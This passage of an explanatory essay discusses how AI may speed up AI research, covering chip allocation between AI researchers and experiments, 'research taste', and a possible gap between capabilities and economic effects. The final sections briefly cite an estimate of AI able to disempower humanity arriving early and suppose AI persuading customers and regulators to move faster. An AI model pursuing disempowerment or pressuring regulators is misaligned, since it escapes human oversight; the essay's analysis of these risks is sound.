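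A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with agents that have such poor judgement. If researchers spent a fifth of their time choosing questions and interpreting results, and AI did everything else instantly, they would work only five times as fast. To work ten times as fast, they would need AI to take over at least nine-tenths of their original work. Anthropic's internal models may be much better than the ones in the two tests, choosing what to do may take up less of a researcher's day than it seems, or the estimate may be too high.

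*How much has discovery accelerated?* (*Q*, August 2026) finds a sharp acceleration in public discoveries of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics, and no dramatic acceleration in optimisations such as faster algorithms. But laboratories have good reason to keep their own optimisations secret, so public records could easily miss a speed-up inside them.

### Experiments and AI researchers need the same chips

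Even when set-up is free, AI researchers use chips that experiments also need. OpenRSI, a project that builds tests for AI research agents, lists three sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for each run. The largest would keep one chip busy for almost two and a half years. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is the brain-based estimate of what one AI worker needs. A laboratory that skipped the largest run could therefore use the chip time for about ten years of an AI researcher's work, at 2,000 hours a year. If AI workers need only a seventieth as much compute, as the token-based estimate suggests, the same chip time would provide about 700 years of work.

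Cotra's formula gives a rough idea of how to divide a laboratory's chips. If AI does all the research labour and the number of chips is fixed, progress is fastest when half of them run AI researchers and half run experiments. Giving 90 per cent to AI researchers almost doubles their number but reduces progress by 40 per cent. The loss is larger if labour is a poorer substitute for experiments than Cotra assumes. With GATE's default ρ of −0.65 and equal weights, it is 58 per cent.

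The formula also shows that the number of AI workers is a poor measure of progress. Seventy AI researchers for every human one, each as good as a person, would multiply research labour by 71. With the same experiments, software would advance only √71, or about 8.4, times as fast. Each researcher, human or AI, would have 1/71 as many experiments as a human researcher has now.

Better researchers could get more out of those experiments. They might find a fault before a run begins, or learn from a small model what would otherwise take a large one. Lifland and colleagues call this skill in choosing experiments "research taste" and give it a central role in their forecast. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did worst at this skill.

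### Capability ahead of its effects

If AI can be put to work on research with little effort but enters other work slowly, its capabilities could run far ahead of its effect on the economy. Laboratories might have AI that can do every office job while insurers are still connecting last year's model to their claims records. Davidson estimated a chance of about 15 per cent that AI able to disempower humanity would arrive before AI added $3 trillion a year to the economy. He thought that adding $3 trillion would require automating only about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks.

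Laboratories could widen the gap deliberately. Chips that serve customers can't run research at the same time, so a laboratory that expects AI to speed up its own progress may prefer to keep its chips for research. Davidson thinks the economic effects could then arrive very suddenly, when the laboratories start selling what they have built. For that to happen, their AI would have to do much of the work of installing itself, or persuade customers and regulators to move faster.

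Laboratories pay for chips with revenue from customers and with money from investors who expect more customers. If slow installation holds down sales for long enough, laboratories will have fewer chips for experiments. Their research will then slow down, even though AI is easy to use there, and the gap will narrow. Investors could postpone this for years if they believed the forecasts.

A large gap would also make economic statistics a poor warning. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that economic signs may appear only long after AI has acquired dangerous capabilities. A government that waited for a jump in productivity could respond years too late. Governments would instead have to track progress inside the laboratories, where the most informative evidence is often confidential.
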